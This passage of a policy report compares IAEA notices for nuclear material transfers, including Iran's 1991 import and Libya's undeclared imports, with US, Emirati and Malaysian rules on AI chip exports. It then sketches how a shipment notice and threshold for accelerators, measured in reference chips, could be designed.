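Frazar and colleagues tested a way to make the software less rigid. Their prototype gives each possible match a score between 0 and 1, and deducts points if the weights, dates or numbers of items differ by more than a set tolerance, initially 60 days for dates. An analyst can then see that a shipment and a receipt almost agree but differ by, for example, two kilograms. The IAEA could use this information to decide what to check at the plant.

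The prototype compares two records only if they have the same element, batch name and corresponding material balance areas. It would therefore miss a batch that the recipient had renamed, and renaming is one of the main reasons matches fail. The researchers also used simulated data and left the merging and renaming of batches within a plant for later work.

The prototype uses a blockchain, a shared ledger in which users can add corrections but can't easily alter earlier entries without leaving evidence. States would post each transfer when it happened, instead of reporting monthly, and the software would immediately look for a match. Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021), in *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, tested a similar system with two national authorities. They reported that it simplified matching and eliminated duplicate reporting.

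Frazar and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary software could provide immediate matching and scores, and that only the tamper-evident record depended on a blockchain. Their version also had a serious confidentiality problem, because each State authority had to be able to read the other authorities' records to find matches. The researchers said this would not be feasible in the present safeguards system.

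## Where the system has missed transfers

Iran and Libya each imported uranium without telling the IAEA, which learned of some shipments more than ten years late. Each undeclared shipment was under one effective kilogram, so neither country broke the advance-notice rule, but both broke the accounting rules, which require a State to report smaller imports too. The government that supplied Iran eventually confirmed the sale to the IAEA. Most of Libya's undeclared uranium came from smugglers, who did not report their sales to anyone.

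### Iran's import from China

In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had received natural uranium in 1991 in three chemical forms. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report by the Director General to the Board, gives the weight of each compound. The uranium content and effective kilograms follow from those weights:

| Compound | Weight | Uranium content | Effective kilograms |
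|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | 1,000 kg | 676 kg | 0.068 |
| Uranium tetrafluoride | 400 kg | 303 kg | 0.030 |
| Uranium dioxide | 400 kg | 353 kg | 0.035 |
| Total | 1,800 kg | 1,332 kg | 0.133 |

The IAEA gives the total as about 1.8 tonnes, or 0.13 effective kilograms. The second figure counts only the natural uranium, and about a quarter of the weight was fluorine and oxygen. Iran could have imported seven times as much without having to give advance notice.

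The Director General's report does not name the supplier. The Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona reported that Iran's nuclear energy chief, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, had admitted that the uranium was Chinese.

#### Iran's argument and the IAEA's answer

In a letter of 26 February 2003, Iran argued that it had not needed to report the import, because it read Articles 34(c) and 95 of its agreement as exempting imports of less than one effective kilogram. The IAEA answered that a State must report all 34(c) material, and that Article 95 only adds a duty to announce larger imports in advance.

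The IAEA's reading is clearly better. A State must request an exemption from safeguards for up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium (paragraph 37), and 10 tonnes is exactly one effective kilogram. If smaller amounts were already outside the accounts, no State would need to ask.

A misreading of the import threshold in Article 95 would also explain only part of what Iran did. Iran had not declared the Tehran laboratory where it kept the uranium. It had not told the IAEA that it converted most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal there in 2000, or that it irradiated some of the dioxide in a research reactor.

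Iran (2003) told the Board in June 2003 that the import was a small amount, meant for testing the processes of a conversion plant. The Director General agreed that the quantities were not large but said they were "not insignificant" for research and development. The uranium metal particularly puzzled the IAEA, because neither Iran's existing power reactor project nor its planned heavy-water reactors needed metal fuel.

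A State can make use of even a small quantity of nuclear material, as Iran did with the hexafluoride. Inspectors found that one cylinder was lighter than declared, and Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms. In October 2003, it admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

#### Why nobody noticed for twelve years

The failure began with Iran's inventory change report, which Iran did not file until 15 April 2003, more than eleven years late. By then, the IAEA could no longer verify some of the material, because Iran had dissolved part of the dioxide in experiments and disposed of some of the waste near Qom.

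The supplier's report should have given the IAEA a second way to learn of the transfer. China is a nuclear-weapon State and did not join the NPT until March 1992, so it had no safeguards agreement that obliged it to report the export. It began to report its trade voluntarily in 1991. According to the Director General's report, the supplier had recently confirmed the transfers after repeated enquiries from the IAEA, which then raised the matter with Iran. The report does not say whether China's voluntary reports had included this shipment.

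It is therefore unclear whether transit matching alerted the IAEA. The agency may have had a Chinese record with no matching receipt, or a tip from another source. In either case, it followed up but could not make China answer.

A supplier with a comprehensive safeguards agreement would have had to report the export in its own accounts. The IAEA would then have had a record of more than 1,300 kilograms of natural uranium being shipped, but no record of its receipt. The amount was far above the 20-kilogram threshold for sending letters, so the IAEA could have written to Iran within months to ask about the shipment.

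A lower threshold for advance notice would probably not have helped, because a government that leaves an import out of its accounts is unlikely to announce it beforehand. But Iran would have lost its excuse if the threshold had been lower, or if paragraph 95 had stated that smaller imports must still enter the accounts.

### Libya's imports

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it had been developing undeclared nuclear capabilities. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page timeline of more than 20 years of work. The table combines the details in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) with those in its final account, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The effective kilograms are calculated on the assumption that none of the uranium was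 enriched.

| Date | Material | Source | Effective kilograms | Reported at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 to July 1980 | Yellowcake containing 587 tonnes of uranium | Niger | Not 34(c) material | No, but Libya had no duty to report it |
| July 1980 to 1981 | Yellowcake containing 1,000 tonnes of uranium | Niger | Not 34(c) material | Yes |
| 1985 | Four compounds containing 56 kg of uranium | Soviet Union | 0.006 | No |
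| 2000 and 2001 | About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Smuggling network | Between 0.1 and 0.15 | No |
| 2002 | About 16 kg of uranium compounds | Clandestine supplier | Less than 0.002 | No |

Almost all of this uranium, by weight, arrived without any breach of the rules. Libya's safeguards agreement entered into force in July 1980, and Libya reported the yellowcake that came after that date. The producers' documents later confirmed the total. The IAEA told the Board that inspectors counted the drums in July 2004 and found all 6,367.

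#### The Soviet samples

In 1985, Libya sent about 100 kilograms of yellowcake to the Soviet Union while the two countries discussed building a conversion plant in Libya. The Soviet Union sent back samples of what such a plant could make, including uranium hexafluoride containing 39 kilograms of uranium. Libya did not have to report the yellowcake because it was going to a nuclear-weapon State, but it did have to report the samples because they included material ready for enrichment.

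The Soviet Union reported its nuclear trade voluntarily, and the shipment was far below the published threshold for those reports. If the IAEA did receive a Soviet record, the hexafluoride sample was large enough for the agency to ask Libya about it. The other three samples, at 5 or 6 kilograms each, were too small to appear in the IAEA's letters.

#### The smuggled uranium

The shipments of 2000 and 2001 came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology. Libya received two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Neither the network nor Libya reported the transfers to the IAEA, so the agency had no shipment or receipt reports to match.

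The IAEA later traced the route the cylinders had taken, but in 2008 it still could not confirm where the uranium came from. It had compared the impurities in the hexafluoride with historical records of similar material and found no match. No one can therefore say whether the country of origin hid the export, knew nothing about it, or had no duty to report it.

Libya bought the 2002 uranium compounds as laboratory standards, which are samples of known composition used to check instruments. Most of the bottles were labelled as substances that contain no uranium. Libya named the supplier in 2005, but authorities in the country where that company claimed to be based said the labels were false. A customs officer who relied on the labels would have had no reason to tell the State authority about the bottles.

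#### Which rules Libya broke

In March 2004, the Board found that Libya had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement and asked the Director General to inform the Security Council. The Director General had identified failures including unreported imports, unreported processing and undeclared facilities. He did not list a failure to give advance notice, because Libya was not required to give any.

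Libya said the network had originally agreed to supply 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, although the IAEA's 2008 account describes this only as a possibility that Libya had explored. Twenty tonnes contain about 13.5 tonnes of natural uranium, or 1.35 effective kilograms, so a single delivery of that size would have required advance notice.

The network could still have avoided the threshold by spreading out the deliveries. The large cylinder was a type that holds about 1,600 kilograms of hexafluoride, or 0.11 effective kilograms. Libya could have imported nine of these from the same country within three months without having to notify the IAEA, then imported the remaining four later. Doing so would have made little difference, since Libya was not reporting its smuggled uranium at all.

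### When both sides conceal a transfer

Advance notices and transit matching both depend on at least one government reporting the shipment. If both governments conceal it, or if smugglers move it without either government's knowledge, the IAEA has no record to start from. A stricter deadline or a more detailed form would not change this.

Concealing a transfer is much riskier when only one side does it. The buyer has to rely on the seller's government to keep the secret indefinitely, even after a change of leadership or a diplomatic quarrel. Iran kept its purchase from China secret for about twelve years, until China confirmed the sale. A buyer also can't easily tell what the seller has reported, because the IAEA keeps each State's reports confidential.

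If a seller with a comprehensive safeguards agreement secretly exports declared uranium, the next physical inventory may also expose the shortfall. To avoid this, the seller would need an undeclared stock or a shipment small enough to pass as measurement error. At a conversion plant that handled 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, the 1.3 tonnes that Iran imported would be less than 0.03% of the total and might well go unnoticed. Several kilograms of plutonium would be much harder to hide in the accounts of a plant that handled only a few hundred kilograms a year.

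The rules on nuclear material also do not cover most of what a secret programme needs. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the network, which arranged for entities in several countries to make and ship the parts. Centrifuge parts are not nuclear material, so INFCIRC/153 did not require anyone to announce the shipments or enter the parts in the accounts.

#### Information from other sources

The IAEA checks States' declarations against its own inspection results, trade information, commercial satellite images and other open sources, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material that a State has not declared.

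Such information helped in Iran. In August 2002, news media reported that the country was building large nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Director General asked about them the following month and visited in February 2003, the month Iran acknowledged the import. Libya is weaker evidence for this kind of detection. The IAEA reconstructed its imports from interviews, documents and samples, but most of that work began only after Libya had confessed.

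An additional protocol is a further agreement that gives the IAEA access to more places and more information, including reports of trade in specified equipment. In his 2003 report on Iran, the Director General said that the IAEA had limited ability to rule out undeclared activities in a State without one. By 30 June 2025, 138 States with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force.

Even then, the IAEA may need years to satisfy itself that a State has declared everything. Once satisfied, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of the State's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) reports that 75 States have this conclusion and 63 others are still under evaluation.

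### How well States report now

The IAEA publishes little about how often States report late. Its 2025 report to the General Conference, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, describes new software for processing declarations and a questionnaire that helps the IAEA assess State authorities. The report's discussion of how the IAEA analyses States' information gives no count of late or missing accounting reports. It mentions a new tool for extracting data from paper declarations, so some States evidently still send information that someone would otherwise have to type in.

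The annual Safeguards Implementation Report goes to the Board. At the Board's June 2026 meeting, Australia asked for the accompanying Safeguards Statement for 2025 to be made public (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). The Australian and EU statements describe some of the report's findings, but neither gives figures for late reports or unmatched transfers.

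The clearest gap they describe concerns the 13 States that still had the original small quantities protocol in June 2025. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for them. Their holdings are probably small, but without an initial report the IAEA has no declared inventory to compare an import against.

Iran is the most serious current case. Between the military attacks of June 2025 and 3 September 2025, the IAEA received no accounting reports on any of Iran's safeguarded facilities (IAEA, 2025). In March 2026, the agency told its Board that Iran was allowing inspectors into facilities the attacks had not affected, but was otherwise not providing the reports or access its safeguards agreement requires (IAEA, 2026). For 2025, the agency could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, including the country's highly enriched uranium.

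The IAEA already has the facilities and their earlier inventories on record, so it knows which of these reports are overdue and can raise them with the Board. It could not do that when Iran failed to file its report in 1991, because it did not know that there was anything to report.

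## Existing rules and proposals for reporting AI chip transfers

No international body receives advance notice when accelerators cross a border. Companies report to national governments, mainly so those governments can enforce export controls. The receiving country's government usually has no duty to tell the exporting country that the chips arrived.

The most important rules are US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied chip registration before the 2024 US election, put the combined share of two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, at more than 95% of the high-end AI chip market. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and they still apply if a foreign owner later sends a chip to another country.

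Most of these controls work through licences. An exporter that applies for a licence tells BIS about a planned sale in advance, as a State tells the IAEA about a planned shipment of uranium. Unlike the IAEA, BIS can block the transfer, by refusing the licence.

US rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the precision of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, has a TPP of about 16,000.

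### The US notice for less powerful chips

One American rule, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), is nominally a notification procedure. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* lets a company export certain chips without a licence if it notifies BIS first. NAC covers exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there. It excludes powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres, so a company might use it for a fast gaming card but not for an H100.

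The NAC exception appears to be still in force. The August 2026 version of *License exceptions*, BIS's guidance page for exporters, included it. BIS abolished several other exceptions in November 2026, but *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Holland & Knight, does not list NAC among them.

The exporter must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before the shipment. It must also provide the chip's TPP, its performance density (roughly, performance relative to chip size) and documents showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed it. BIS has 25 days to decide whether the export needs a licence after all. If no licence is needed, the exporter receives a confirmation number to enter in its electronic export declaration.

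In practice, the exporter is asking for permission. BIS can suspend the 25-day period if the US government runs out of funding, a disaster interrupts BIS's work or its computers fail for several days. The shipment has to wait during the suspension, whereas a nuclear shipment does not have to wait for the IAEA.

BIS may also know little about the timing of later shipments. An exporter can use one notice for several shipments of the same product to the same end user, as long as they stay within the quantity and value stated in the notice, which can be estimates of future sales. If a company notifies BIS in January that it will sell 5,000 cards to a Chinese animation studio, it can send them in five consignments during the year without another notice. A combined notice for nuclear shipments still has to give the dates.

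The exporter must give notice for any number of chips. Each notice can name only one consignee and one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. BIS therefore knows who should end up with the chips, but the exception does not require the buyer to confirm receipt.

### Licensed sales to China

More powerful accelerators need a licence. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to send them to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, falls within these limits. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year as a result of the change.

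Under the new policy, an independent laboratory in the United States must review every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The laboratory can test a representative sample, which it chooses itself. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave.

This check is similar to an IAEA inspector measuring the enrichment of fuel before a plant packs it. It is stricter in one respect, because the IAEA can let a shipment go without an inspection. But the exporter selects and pays the laboratory, subject to rules on the laboratory's independence. The certificate has to cover the chips' performance but not how many are in the shipment, so it would still be accurate if someone removed half of them on the way. The laboratory doesn't have to seal the containers, and nobody has to repeat the check in China.

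BIS also limits total exports of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP. For example, a company that has delivered 200,000 chips of one model to American customers since the model went on sale can send up to 100,000 to China and Macau.

To check that a seller has kept within this limit, BIS needs a running total of the seller's exports, which resembles a simple form of nuclear accounting. But the total comes from the seller's sales figures, so it does not include smuggled chips, and it would not fall if a Chinese buyer resold its chips abroad. BIS therefore could not use it to find out how many accelerators are in China.

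The application must describe the buyer's security and its procedures for screening customers who would use the chips over the internet. It must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries. BIS might make confirmation of delivery a condition of an individual licence, but the January policy does not require it.

### Small shipments and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Under its exception for small shipments, called Low Processing Performance, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s.

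Unlike the nuclear threshold, which applies to the combined total of small shipments to the same State, this one applied to each buyer separately. Ten unrelated companies in one country could have imported about 17,000 H100s a year between them.

The low-volume exception had little chance to operate. BIS (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had described it as rescinded. BIS formally rescinded the rule, including the exception, on 19 November 2026.

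### The November 2026 rule

The rescission was part of a larger change. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion here means that chips reach a user or country the exporter was not authorised to supply.

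Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence to receive chips in these five countries if certain reporting requirements are met. The reports are monthly, so they probably cover past shipments. Two law firms disagree about who must send them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to the recipients, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) assigns it to whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

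If an American cloud company in Malaysia has to report the chips it receives, BIS can compare that report with the exporter's declaration, much as the IAEA matches an import with an export. If the exporter reports instead, both documents come from the same side of the transaction, and BIS still doesn't know whether the chips arrived.

The rule also covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, or several working together, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s.

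A data centre can cross this limit long after it receives the chips. Suppose a company in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company a year later. The rental needs permission from BIS even though no chips cross a border. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance.

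In the nuclear system, the exporting State is responsible for the material until the importing State takes over responsibility. The United States tries to keep control of an AI chip wherever it goes, although it may have no officials in the country where the chip ends up and no right to inspect the building that houses it.

American controls also depend on who owns the buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a business with a Chinese parent company, even if that business is outside China. A notice that gave only the destination country would omit the buyer's ownership.

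### Recipients that need no licence

BIS takes a different approach to the United Arab Emirates, approving recipients rather than reviewing each sale. Under a rule effective 10 July 2026, BIS (2026) let the Emirati government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the companies. They include the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

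The list sets no maximum quantity and does not require notice of individual shipments. This makes trade easier, but BIS loses the information a licence application would have contained. BIS may still be able to use export declarations to count exports from the United States. In the nuclear system, even a State that the IAEA trusts completely must report each import, because the accounts would otherwise be wrong.

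### Malaysia's notice

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and announced a requirement of 30 days' advance notice. The rules cover chips that only pass through Malaysia, whereas transit countries do not have to report nuclear shipments to the IAEA.

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If Malaysia introduces this requirement, its government will have information on chips coming in as well as going out. It could then keep a rough national total, although this might not include chips that companies import for resale. Another government could compare its own exports with this total only if Malaysia shared the figures.

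The table sets these rules beside the nuclear procedure:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | When | Minimum quantity | Confirmation of receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | Both States to the IAEA | Before packing and before unpacking | One effective kilogram | Receiving State's accounts, or a separate confirmation |
| US NAC exception | Exporter to BIS | 25 days before the first shipment | None | Not required |
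| US licences for China | Exporter to BIS | Before export | None | Not required by the January 2026 policy |
| US companies in the five countries | Exporter or recipient to BIS (summaries differ) | Monthly | None given | Only if the recipient reports |
| Approved recipients in the Emirates | No shipment notice in the list's terms | – | – | Not required by the list |
| Malaysia's export notice | Company to the Malaysian authorities | 30 days before the shipment | None announced | None announced |

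The American and Malaysian notice periods are longer than the two weeks in paragraph 92. The main thing missing is a second report from the other side of the border.

### Diversion cases

A case in Singapore shows why the second report would be useful. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use certain servers. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to Malaysia. A few days after the charges, Singapore's home affairs minister said the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination.

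If Malaysia had recorded the servers on arrival and shared that record, Singapore could at least have asked the named recipient to produce them. Singapore would also have needed to know about any later export, because the servers could have left Malaysia after arriving.

Matching would have helped less in an American case. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. If an exporter declares accelerators as something else, the authorities have no record of an accelerator shipment and will not look for a receipt. The IAEA had the same problem with the mislabelled bottles of uranium compounds that Libya bought in 2002.

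Investigators could find such a shipment more easily if they had a record of who held the chips before they disappeared. The manufacturer knows how many chips it made and who bought them. If the first buyer had to account for each chip, any it exported under a false declaration would be missing from its count, much as a secret export of uranium leaves a shortfall at the next physical inventory.

In another case, which is still unresolved, Democrats in the House of Representatives were seeking records of an investigation into possible chip diversion involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, as of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Their request is not yet evidence that any chips were diverted.

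### Proposals for a US chip registry

A registry would supply the missing record of who holds each chip. In the policy that Convergence Analysis evaluated, manufacturers would register high-end AI chips with BIS, and owners would report transfers. The manufacturers' requirement would be fairly easy to enforce because BIS would deal with only two or three American companies. Most other designers of such chips keep them and sell access over the internet.

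Those companies' chips would be easy to miss if the registry recorded only sales. A cloud company could move 10,000 of its own accelerators from Ireland to India without selling any. A nuclear plant that sends its own material to another country has to record it in the accounts as an export, whoever owns it afterwards.

The second part would be harder. The United States already makes American companies report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The US government could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but that could cause a dispute with allies worried about American surveillance. BIS would also need more money, which only Congress can normally provide.

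The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips before they could be exported. A company with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Like the special report under paragraph 97 of INFCIRC/153, this report would depend on somebody discovering the problem. The registry would instead create a routine record of each transfer, so that BIS could notice when a record was missing.

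### Proposals for an international system

Other countries have little reason to trust the records from any of these American measures, because only the US government can see them. International proposals would give some of this work to a shared body.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Countries would regulate the development of the most advanced AI, and an International AI Agency would certify their rules. A country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Article III.2 of the NPT places a similar condition on nuclear supplies.

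The agreement would develop in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry.
2. A chain of custody records who holds the chips, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips.
4. The agreement supports the International AI Agency's own monitoring.

The first two stages would provide much of what nuclear accounting provides. A unique identifier is better than a batch name for matching records, because a buyer can't merge two chips into one. A chain of custody would have to record who took over a chip as well as who sent it, so it would include a form of receipt. But a custody record can be updated after a chip has moved, so it would not by itself give auditors a chance to see the shipment before it left.

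Belfield argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Having so few manufacturers makes it easier to register new chips, but helps less afterwards, when the chips may have thousands of owners. The case for the agreement also assumes that the most advanced AI will continue to need very large numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed this.

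The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production and monitor how their owners use them.

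Locating existing chips would serve the same purpose as the initial report of nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. Without a starting figure, reports of later transfers can't show how many chips a country has. The coalition would supplement mandatory reports from owners with other sources, including supply chain records, intelligence gathering, short-notice inspections, measurements of power consumption and whistleblowers. The IAEA had to add other sources to its accounting system over time, while this proposal includes them from the beginning.

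The agreement would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues say verification is practical because developing the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

That is true of the most advanced models, but the proposed limit is much lower. About 750 H100s, the number in BIS's remote-access threshold, could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly a month at half their maximum speed for 16-bit calculations, and 75 could do it in about ten months. The coalition would therefore have to detect the loss of fairly small numbers of chips, so a rule that required notice only for large shipments would not be enough.

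Scher and colleagues cite several earlier studies on methods of monitoring chip use, including an Oxford-led 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues on verifying international AI agreements. Unlike a transfer notice, such monitoring checks what known chips are doing. A chip that disappeared on its way to a monitored data centre would be missed unless somebody had recorded that it was supposed to arrive.

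## What a notice for an accelerator shipment would have to say, and when

A notice for accelerators could keep most of the entries in paragraphs 92 and 95. It would need to list serial numbers instead of weights and set its threshold in a different unit. It would also need a new definition of "prepared for shipping", because companies often make accelerators in one country and build them into servers in another. The design below assumes an agreement under which States notify an international monitoring body of accelerator shipments, as they now notify the IAEA of nuclear transfers. Its rules and numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

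### A unit for unequal chips

A simple count of chips would have the same weakness as an ordinary weight limit for nuclear material. Forty of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators can do about as much computing as 100 H100s. TPP puts both on one scale:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits*

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

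Totals in TPP quickly run into the millions. An agreement could make them easier to read by defining 16,000 TPP, about one H100, as one reference chip. Belfield already describes future data centres in H100 equivalents.

| Accelerator | TPP (approximate) | Reference chips | Number equal to 100 reference chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 0.15 | 675 |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 320 |
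| Nvidia H100 | 16,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 40 |

American exporters already calculate such totals. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* required companies applying to export AI chips to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in each product. Using a total also avoids arguments over what counts as one chip. A GB200 accelerator contains two pieces of silicon in one package, but two pieces at 20,000 TPP each add up to the same total as one at 40,000.

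Everyone would have to use the same kind of performance figure. Some manufacturers publish "sparse" figures, which assume the chip can skip part of the calculation, while "dense" figures assume it does all of it. Nvidia's sparse figures are often twice its dense ones, and a State that used them would report twice as many reference chips. In *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), Qualcomm describes the dense figure as the true performance of the hardware and warns that sparse methods tend to make neural networks less accurate, though it has an interest in the comparison because it usually publishes dense figures. US rules use the dense figure.

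TPP is an imperfect counterpart to the effective kilogram because it has no discount for weak chips, whereas the effective kilogram gives much less weight to diluted uranium-235. Weak chips are harder to use than strong ones because someone has to connect more of them and keep them working together. A minimum performance per chip would at least exclude ordinary consumer electronics. It would serve a similar purpose to the 34(c) stage, where full nuclear safeguards begin.

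US controls have used a TPP of 4,800 as their main cut-off, which would include the A100 but not the H20. That cut-off would suit an agreement concerned only with training. But TPP does not count memory, and the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than an H100, which matters for running finished models. An agreement that also covered the use of models would need a lower cut-off or an additional one based on memory.

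### Why the rules would need revision

Nobody has had to revise the effective kilogram since 1971 because plutonium's physical properties have not changed, but chips keep improving. A faster chip has a higher TPP, so shipments of fewer and fewer chips would reach a fixed threshold. If the two generations after the GB200 each improved on the last by a factor of 2.5, as the GB200 did on the H100, a single server with eight accelerators would count as 125 reference chips.

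Whether the threshold should rise to compensate depends on what the agreement limits. Belfield expects the computing thresholds used in AI regulation to rise over time so that they affect only a few of the most advanced systems. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation, which is a reason not to raise them. If an agreement prohibits training runs above a fixed number of operations, the threshold for notices should stay fixed too, because a prohibited run would still need the same computing capacity, measured in reference chips, even if that capacity fitted into fewer boxes.

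The formula can also become outdated. Until 2006, US export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), several government departments concluded that this measure had not kept up with advances in computer architecture. It did not distinguish systems built from cheap, widely available processors from specialised high-end machines. Its replacement counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits scientific computing but is of little use for comparing AI chips. The criteria for AI chips changed even faster. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified them only a year after the original rule of October 2022.

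TPP already seems to have the same problem. Nvidia's GB300 accelerator is about 50% faster than the GB200 on 4-bit numbers, but about equally fast on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. TPP uses only the highest result, so it rises from 40,000 to 60,000, although a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gains much less.

The IAEA text offers some ideas for keeping the rules current. Paragraph 37 allows the Board to raise the limits on exempted material for all States at once. Paragraph 23 suggests a simplified procedure for amending the detailed rules, including those on transfers and the definition of the effective kilogram. But if the Board adds a new substance to the definition of nuclear material, the change applies to a State only after that State accepts it (paragraph 112). This would be a poor rule for accelerators, because a State could keep each new type out of the accounts by not accepting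 the change.

### How large a shipment should need a notice

The threshold for plutonium is one kilogram, an eighth of a significant quantity. An agreement on accelerators would need its own significant quantity, based on what it prohibits. Under the limit Scher and colleagues propose, this could be 750 reference chips, enough to complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. An eighth of that is 94, so a threshold of 100 reference chips, or 1.6 million TPP, would be about as strict as the one for plutonium.

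A more permissive agreement could use a much higher threshold. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual level at which governments give AI training extra scrutiny. Completing a run of that size in a month would take about 75,000 reference chips. An eighth of that is about 9,400 reference chips, equivalent to more than 50 large racks of GB200 accelerators.

#### Split orders

Suppose a supplier sends three consignments of 12 servers within three months, and each server contains eight H100s. Each consignment comes to 96 reference chips, just below the threshold of 100, but together they come to 288. Whether the supplier's government has to give notice depends on which shipments the rule adds together:

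| Where the three consignments go | Added up by State | Added up by buyer | Added up by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one data centre | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Three buyers sharing one data centre | Notice | No notice | Notice |
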